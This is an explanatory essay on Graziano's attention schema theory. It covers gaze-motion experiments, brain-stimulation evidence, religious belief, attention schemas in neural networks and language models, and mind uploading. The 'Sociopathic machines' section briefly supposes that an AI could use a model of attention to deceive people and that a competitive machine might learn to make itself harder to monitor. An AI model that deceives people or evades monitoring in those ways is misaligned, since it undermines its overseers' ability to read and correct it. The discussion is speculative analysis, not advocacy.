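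They published that test a few months later, as *Visual motion assists in social cognition* (2020). Participants saw two cartoon faces on either side of an object, such as a football, and had to say which face was paying more attention to it. The faces were mirror images, so there was no right answer. Behind them, dots moved at random, except in a strip between one face and the object, where 30% of the dots drifted towards the object. Only 7 of 657 people noticed the drift.

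Across three versions of the experiment, with 279 people in all, participants chose the face with the hidden stream 52.5% of the time. In the controls, the figure was 50.8% when the dots flowed from the object to the face and 49.3% when compass needles replaced the faces. In a third control, which bears on Görner's objection, people saw the original display but had to say who was more likely to reach for the object first, and the stream made no significant difference (50.5%). The difference between the three main experiments and the three controls was significant in a direct comparison (P = 0.008).

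This is better evidence than the tube experiment. It shows that faint motion can change judgements about attention, though only in about one choice in forty. It doesn't show that the brain normally generates such motion itself, and the signal in the scanner could still have come from people expecting an action.

It is also unclear what a motion signal would mean. Guterstam and Graziano suggest that the brain draws a quick sketch with moving arrows to keep track of who is attending to what. But an arrow on a map shows which way to go without suggesting that anything flows along the road. The brain might similarly use motion circuits to link a face to an object without leading anyone to think of minds as fluid.

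### Attempts to repeat the results

Most of the follow-up work uses the motion aftereffect. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards, because the brain's response to downward motion has weakened. In *Implied motion as a possible mechanism for encoding other people's attention* (2020), Guterstam and Graziano reported that a still picture of someone gazing at an object has a similar effect. Afterwards people were slower to detect real motion in the direction of the gaze.

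Renet, Randall and Guterstam (2024), in *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*, repeated this with a different measure. After people saw a face looking at a tree, about 1.2% of the dots had to drift in the direction of the gaze before the display looked evenly balanced. The effect disappeared when the face looked away from the tree, and the difference between the two conditions was significant (P = 0.0083). The researchers excluded 45% of participants, mostly because those people couldn't see which way the dots were moving even in the easiest trials.

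A larger study from the same group, *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze are restricted to the line of sight* (2026), placed the dots at five heights. The effect was significant only on the line between the eyes and the tree, where it was 1.36%. Renet, Löfström and colleagues take this as strong support for a beam with a definite location. But the effect just above the line was 0.96%, a difference of less than one standard error. With a blindfolded face, the effect on the line was 0.55%, and here too the researchers tested each condition only against zero. The exclusion rate was 47%.

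Guterstam also co-wrote *Exploring the electrophysiological basis of a novel mechanism for the social perception of attention* (2023), a conference abstract about four surgical patients with electrodes in their brains. A program trained on moving dots identified the direction of gaze 57% to 67% of the time, but did no better than chance when the face was blindfolded.

There is little independent support for these findings. FORRT, an open-science group that records replications, lists one successful repeat in its entry *A Motion Aftereffect From Still Photographs Depicting Motion*, but that aftereffect comes from ordinary action photographs, which have nothing to do with gaze. For gaze itself, the one apparently independent repeat is *Visual Force Fields*, a student symposium poster by Dstasio and Gage from the University of Michigan. They tested 120 people online and found slower reactions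 to motion that matched the direction of a face's gaze. Their abstract mentions no blindfold or other control. It is a pity that no outside laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the tube experiment, which is cheap to run and is the only one of these studies in which gaze seems to push anything.

### The temporoparietal junction

The scans point to the region that Graziano had already named as the most likely location of the attention schema. If people use this region to attribute awareness to themselves as well as to others, disrupting it should disrupt their own awareness.

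In *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others* (2014), Y. T. Kelly, Webb and colleagues tested whether judging what someone else is aware of and being aware of something oneself rely on the same brain mechanisms. They scanned people who were judging what a cartoon face was aware of, and noted which spots in the temporoparietal junction became active. Then, while the same people tried to detect something on a screen, the researchers delivered brief magnetic pulses to their brains. Pulses aimed at the active spots impaired detection, but pulses aimed at nearby spots had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that the two abilities share at least some brain mechanisms.

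The experiment provides stronger evidence than overlapping scans because it shows that interfering with the brain has an effect. But Graziano and Kastner had acknowledged a rival view that the temporoparietal junction has a general role in attention and no special role in social thought. A pulse that disrupted attention itself would also make people miss things on a screen.

Hemispatial neglect, the loss of awareness of one side of space, raises a similar difficulty. The theory would predict its link with the temporoparietal junction, but other researchers place the critical damage higher up, in the parietal lobe. Graziano and Kastner think part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Some clinicians ask patients to cross out short lines scattered over a page, and patients skip the lines they aren't aware of. Others ask them to mark the middle of one long line. Patients can see this line,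 so their errors reveal a bias rather than a lack of awareness. Graziano and Kastner predict two kinds of neglect, one from damage to the control of attention and the other from damage to the brain's model of attention. Consistent with this prediction, some studies that used the crossing-out test found damage lower down, near the temporoparietal junction.

They also suggest that damage to a seat of awareness removes only half of a person's awareness because both hemispheres support awareness, though the right does more.

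Evidence from out-of-body experiences bears more directly on souls. In 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues electrically stimulated the right temporoparietal junction of an awake patient, who then felt herself leave her body. Other researchers have used virtual reality to produce milder versions in healthy people. Graziano and Kastner argue that if awareness were just a by-product of busy neurons, there would be no reason for it to feel located in any particular place. Since its apparent location can be wrong, the brain must be working it out.

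That is a good argument that the brain computes where the self is, but a model of the body could do this without a model of attention. People who seem to float near the ceiling during the stimulation also remain aware the whole time, so their experience better explains how someone could come to believe that souls travel than why they believe in an inner essence at all.

### From picturing minds to believing in spirits

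Psychologists have studied religious belief more directly by asking whether it is linked to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others perceive, believe and intend. Aiyana Willard and Ara Norenzayan gave questionnaires to samples of 492 and 920 people for *Cognitive biases explain religious belief, paranormal belief, and belief in life's purpose* (2013). People who scored higher on thinking about other minds tended to be more dualist about mind and body, and more dualist people were more likely to believe in God and the paranormal. The tendency to see purpose in natural events accounted for a smaller part of the link between thinking about other minds and these beliefs.

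This is roughly the order one would expect from Graziano's account, with ideas about minds coming before ideas about spirits. But questionnaires filled in at one sitting can't establish the order, because a religious upbringing could also make people more dualist. Another finding is hard to explain on his account: the tendency to see human qualities in objects and animals was associated with paranormal belief but unrelated to belief in God. If belief in gods came from attributing minds too readily, the people who do this most readily should be the most religious.

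Later work has cast doubt on the first link as well. In *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers, but credibility enhancing displays do* (2017), David Maij and colleagues reported five studies with more than 67,000 participants in total. Measures of mind-reading did not consistently predict belief in supernatural agents in the Netherlands, Switzerland or the United States. Growing up around adults who visibly acted on their faith did predict it strongly.

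Graziano's theory could explain why skill makes little difference. It holds that everybody has a model of attention, and a crude model might work as well as a refined one for imagining a ghost. But if so, surveys of this kind can't support his theory when they find that skill makes a large difference.

In *Intuitive Dualism and Afterlife Beliefs* (2021), the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues examined whether dualism is universal. They asked people in six populations, including several non-Western societies, which of a person's abilities continue after death. As earlier studies had found, people thought knowledge and desires were more likely to continue than bodily functions. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett and colleagues conclude that human psychology makes dualism possible but not the default.

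This result counts most against Bloom's view that people are dualists by nature. It counts less against Graziano's claim that people picture a living mind as ghostly, but it is evidence against the idea that everyone's model of attention leads them to the idea of an afterlife.

None of the gaze experiments measured belief in spirits, so they can't show whether people with a stronger gaze effect believe more in ghosts, souls or gods. Guterstam and colleagues speculate about such a link, citing Superman's heat vision and the Jedi of *Star Wars*, in a passage Gelman thought well over the top. The tube task is poorly suited to testing the link, because each person's score with the eyes open rests on 32 trials and the scores vary widely around a small average. Researchers would need a measure that gives the same person similar results on different days. They would also have to say beforehand how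 much people should vary, because if everyone has nearly the same model of attention, the theory gives little reason to expect believers and sceptics to differ.

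## Machines with an attention schema, and mind uploading

The clearest test of Graziano's theory would be to switch off someone's attention schema and see whether their belief in an inner essence disappeared too. No technique can do this yet. Prospect's *How Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano uncovers the magic of the human consciousness* (2020) quotes him as expecting "a weird gap", which the person might not notice because the mechanism for noticing would also be affected. Machines are easier to experiment on, since engineers can build the same system with and without an attention schema.

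### Building the machine

In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb (2018) describe a robot looking at an apple. They add one part at a time, using only parts that engineers could already make, and question the robot at each stage.

The robot starts with a camera and a computer that builds a simplified model of the apple. This gives it what psychologists call objective awareness, meaning that it has taken in information about the apple and can use it to guide its behavior. A laptop is aware of whatever you type into it in the same sense. Graziano and Webb then add a language system that searches the model and puts what it finds into words. The robot can now report that there is an apple, and that it is red and round with a stem. But it can't answer the question "Are you aware of the apple?", because the model contains no information about awareness or about "you".

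Adding a model of the self lets the robot give its height and say that it likes Beethoven. But when asked about its mental relationship to the apple, it has no information connecting itself to the apple. Graziano and Webb therefore add an attention schema, which describes the robot's attention to the apple as a kind of possession inside the robot that lets it react to the apple.

The robot now says it has a mental possession of the apple. When asked for details, it says this possession exists inside it but has no physical properties. If someone suggests that it is only a machine reading out its internal models, it denies having any, because the models contain no information identifying them as models.

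In a 2017 paper for engineers, Graziano explains that a robot has to answer from a detailed model beneath its language, so that its answers stay consistent when the questions change. A phone playing a recording of "I am aware of the apple" wouldn't count as aware. The language system is optional. Without it, the robot would be more like a rat, which on this theory can be aware of an apple without being able to say so.

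The design is least convincing in how it connects the attention schema to the language system. Graziano and Webb describe the schema's contents in English from the start, and they admit to giving the robot sophisticated verbal skills. If a network learned its own attention model, that model would consist of numbers, and something would have to turn them into talk of a non-physical essence. The robot might just as well report "focus: apple, strength 0.8". This raises Kammerer's question about missing detail again, in a form that engineers could test.

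If the design works, the robot will share the human intuition of a soul, which Graziano calls a "quirky side effect" of controlling attention. It could also use its schema to model other people's attention, and would then attribute the same inner essence to them. A robot that did this as readily as people do might sense someone in an empty room. Graziano cautions that a machine whose attention worked differently from ours might need a different model of it, and might describe itself without claiming consciousness as people understand it.

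### Attention in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, already contain a mechanism their designers named attention. A transformer breaks text into short pieces, or an image into patches. For each piece, it calculates how relevant other pieces are, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to set how much information it takes from each. A larger weight on one piece leaves less for the rest, which loosely resembles the competition among signals in the brain.

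But a transformer can calculate these weights without containing any description of them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, interprets Graziano's theory to mean that current language models arguably have attention but would still need a model that describes it. Training could produce such a model without anyone designing it if it helped the network perform its task, so the basic design of a transformer doesn't settle whether a particular one has an attention schema.

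### Networks that predict their own attention

Researchers have added attention schemas to small networks. In several early versions, the network controlled a moving spotlight of visual attention better when it had a schema. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu and colleagues trained groups of agents with transformer-style attention on visual tasks that required coordination. The agents did better when they had also learned to predict their own attention.

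Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked into why. A schema might help an agent understand others, or make the agent easier for others to understand. They trained networks to classify pictures, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks. Some networks also had to predict their own attention, a task that carried 5% of the weight in training. The researchers recorded each network's attention weights, made a scrambled copy of every record, and trained other networks to tell the real records from the scrambled ones.

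| Network that produced the record | Network that judged it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | With a schema | 80.9% |
| With a schema | Without | 70.6% |
| Without | With a schema | 54.6% |
| Without | Without | 52.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. A schema in the judging network added about ten percentage points when the other network also had one, and less than two when it didn't. A schema in the network that produced the record added 18 to 26 points, so the main effect was to make a network easier for another network to read.

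Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict itself learns to become simpler and more regular. Premakumar and colleagues, including Graziano, had proposed this earlier in 2024 to explain changes in networks that learned to predict their own internal activity. But the networks with a schema also had a mechanism that switched off some of their attention weights, and the researchers recorded the weights after it had acted. The resulting gaps may make a pattern easier to tell from its scrambled copy, whether or not the network can predict itself. Testing networks that had the switching mechanism but made no predictions would help to separate the two explanations.

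The schema did not significantly change how well networks classified pictures or learned a second picture task. This is evidence against the idea that just any extra circuitry would have helped.

In the last experiment, two networks painted a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels to paint without knowing what the other was about to choose, and they shared a reward:

R = 0.5 × (newly painted pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × pixels that both chose)

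Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema learned to paint cautiously while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, but not the other way round.

They accept that being easy to read is probably a disadvantage in competition. This makes the result harder to apply to evolution, since animals also face predators and rivals, and a predictable deer is easier to catch.

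Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, built a different kind of schema into transformers. Their module compresses the network's attention scores by matching them to entries in a learned codebook, rebuilds the scores from those entries, and adds the result to the originals. They report that image classifiers with the module learned faster and became more accurate, and they describe its performance on noisy images as robust. Farrell and colleagues found no such gain in classification, so the gain may depend on the design. The module holds a simplified description of attention and uses it to adjust attention, but it rebuilds the current pattern instead of forecasting the next one. Compression can also make a network more robust for reasons unrelated to modelling attention.

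None of these experiments involved asking a network about itself. They test whether a schema is useful, not whether it would lead a machine to claim that it has an inner essence.

### Language models

Chatbots pose the reverse problem, because they talk fluently about experience but it is unclear what that talk is based on. In the 2026 interview summarised by PRISM, Graziano said that language models have some pieces of the puzzle, particularly in how they represent concepts, but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. A person can't stop modelling their own attention, whereas a chatbot will change its description of itself on request, for example by saying it is a pirate.

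A language model learns largely by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write about what they feel and notice. A model that predicts such text well can produce "I am aware of the apple" where a person would, whatever is happening inside it. Developers can then train it further to make such claims or to deny them. If Graziano is right about people, what they write about their awareness describes the contents of their attention schemas, so a model could learn the descriptions without having a schema of its own.

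What a machine says about itself is weak evidence that it has an attention schema. In a 2017 paper, Graziano wrote that a machine answering from a rich internal model could give flexible, self-consistent answers. Chatbots can now give such answers for long stretches, but it is unclear whether they have such a model. In the same paper, he objected to integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system combines information. One of his reasons was that complex technology "has not announced its consciousness yet". Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues write in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026) that leading models now frequently announce that they are conscious.

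Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt tried to draw out such claims in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). They told models to focus on their own focusing, and the models reported experience. But the prompt sounds much like a meditation instruction, and human writing about meditation is full of reports of awareness.

Studies that look inside the models are more informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models could sometimes report a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity. The researchers say their results don't bear directly on phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 openly available models had internal representations that set their own messages apart, and that no model could recognise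 its own messages without this marker. The marker is a rudimentary self-model, but it tracks who wrote each message, not what the model is attending to.

Normandale and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to Graziano's question. Researchers would look for something inside a model that seems to represent its attention, alter it, and see whether this changes both what the model prioritises and its statements about itself. If it did, those statements would have a source other than remembered text, though this wouldn't show that experience produced them.

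In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several theories to avoid relying on any one. They followed it with a journal article, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025). The indicator from Graziano's theory is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". A system that has it is a somewhat better candidate for consciousness, but one that lacks it could still be a candidate on other grounds.

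*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) also treats the theory as one view among several. On that view, self-modelling is strong evidence of consciousness and nearly required for it, while attention alone is not enough.

### Sociopathic machines

Graziano wants engineers to build machines with attention schemas mainly for safety. In his 2017 paper, he describes human sociopaths as people who know intellectually that others have minds but don't automatically perceive them. He thinks empathy grows out of this perception, so he considers computers without it sociopaths, and far more dangerous than computers that have it. PRISM reports that he still thinks people are building sociopathic machines and regards conscious AI as a safer bet than "zombie AI".

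But perceiving that someone is aware is different from caring about them. A pickpocket, for example, has to know where the victim's attention is. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes lists deceiving people among the uses of an attention schema in *Book review* (2020), his review of *Rethinking Consciousness*. He still finds Graziano's proposal reasonable, but he presumes that the machines would also have other human-like emotions, perhaps without jealousy.

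The argument here seems to depend mostly on emotions. Graziano thinks that current language models almost certainly have none, because they lack an autonomic nervous system, which controls things like heartbeat and sweating. If he is right, adding only an attention schema could produce a machine that accurately models what you are aware of but feels nothing about it. Such a machine would be closer to the usual idea of a sociopath than one that can't perceive minds at all.

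The experiments by Farrell and colleagues suggest a better safety argument, that a machine with an attention schema might be easier to monitor. So far, though, this has been tested only with small networks reading other small networks. A machine trained to compete might also learn to make itself harder to read.

### What an upload would need

If a mind is a pattern of information processing, copying the pattern should copy the mind. SelfAwarePatterns' *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013) quotes an essay in which Graziano compares uploading to the phonograph, which captures the pattern of a sound without its physical source. A computer would need to copy only the details that affect how the brain works.

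On Graziano's theory, what people call the soul is the brain's description of its own attention, which is stored in neurons like everything else the brain knows. A good enough scan would include it, though someone who believes in souls might expect the scan to miss the most important part. The upload would then report an inner essence as confidently as the original did. Byrnes remarks that the book's chapter on uploading has little to do with the rest of the book. He has a point, since anyone who thinks the mind is what the brain does can accept uploading without an attention schema. The theory mainly helps to explain why people feel that something would be left behind.

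The practical difficulties are enormous. Graziano explains in *How close are we to uploading our minds?* (2019) that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between them. There are hundreds or perhaps thousands of types of synapse, which work at different speeds and change at different rates. Some neurons also release chemicals that affect many others at once, and cells called glia probably influence the signals too. According to BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), the neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall believes that memory also depends on how easily each neuron fires, which a map of connections doesn't show.

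In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Michael Graziano on The Evolution of Consciousness and Mind Uploading*, an interview from about 2015, Graziano estimated that even a crude upload would need a scan at a resolution of around 100 nanometres. The best MRI scans of living brains resolve about half a millimetre, which is 5,000 times coarser in each direction. Showing the details of single synapses with MRI would take a magnetic field strong enough to cook the person. Electron microscopes show much finer detail, but only in dead tissue. Graziano expects computing power to be an easier problem than scanning.

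Graziano thinks language models lack emotions because they have no bodies. If he is right, a simulated brain would lack them too unless the computer also simulated the heart, gut and glands.

In the interview, Graziano called uploading "possible and even inevitable" and expected a first crude attempt on an animal such as a mouse or a frog within fifty years. By 2019, he was saying that uploading people was probably hundreds of years away. Sebastian Seung, another Princeton neuroscientist, has argued that uploading may never be possible, according to Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*.

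In the PRISM interview, Graziano compared the challenge of uploading a mind to that of detecting gravitational waves. Einstein predicted these ripples in space in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015 with instruments that could measure a change in length much smaller than a proton. The comparison fits because uploading breaks no known physical law but needs extraordinarily precise instruments. However, it makes uploading sound somewhat easier than it is, because physicists knew from Einstein's equations what signal to look for, whereas Graziano accepts that neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a brain they would have to record.

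### Two people with one past

Films often show a person vanishing from the real world when they enter a computer. Graziano calls this "total nonsense", because copying a mind leaves the original where it was. Suppose Anna has her brain scanned on Tuesday. One woman gets up from the scanner and another wakes in a simulation, and both remember Anna's childhood and the walk to the clinic. By Wednesday they will know different things, so they can't both be Anna in the sense of being the same person. Engineers could then make millions of copies and link some so that they shared thoughts. Graziano expects the idea of individuality to break down as a result.

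In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case, in which a scanner builds a replica of you on Mars but leaves you on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit concluded that your situation is about as good as ordinary survival, because identity isn't what matters in survival.

Parfit's main argument uses a different operation, in which surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body. If only one half survived, with your memories and character, you would have survived. It would be strange if you died because the second transplant also succeeded, yet you can't be identical to two different people. Parfit inferred that what matters is the continuation of your memories, intentions and character, which can happen in two people at once. On his view, once we know everything about the two women's bodies and minds, there is no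 further fact about which is really Anna.

Eric Olson argued for an opposing view in *The Human Animal* (1997), that each of us is a living organism. On this view, the scanner doesn't move an organism anywhere, so Anna is the woman who gets up, and the woman in the simulation is someone new who wrongly remembers being her. If Anna then dies, the upload may comfort her family, but she hasn't survived. An essay in Philosophy Now is similarly sceptical that a person is identical with the "information" in their brain. Olson's view has its own awkward consequence. If surgeons moved the thinking parts of Anna's brain into another body, he would have to say that she stayed behind with a nearly empty skull.

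Graziano's theory gives Parfit some support. It suggests that people feel one of the two women must be the real Anna because the attention schema depicts a single essence in a single place, which couldn't go to both women. This is a reason to distrust the feeling, but it isn't an argument against Olson, who doesn't believe in an inner essence either.
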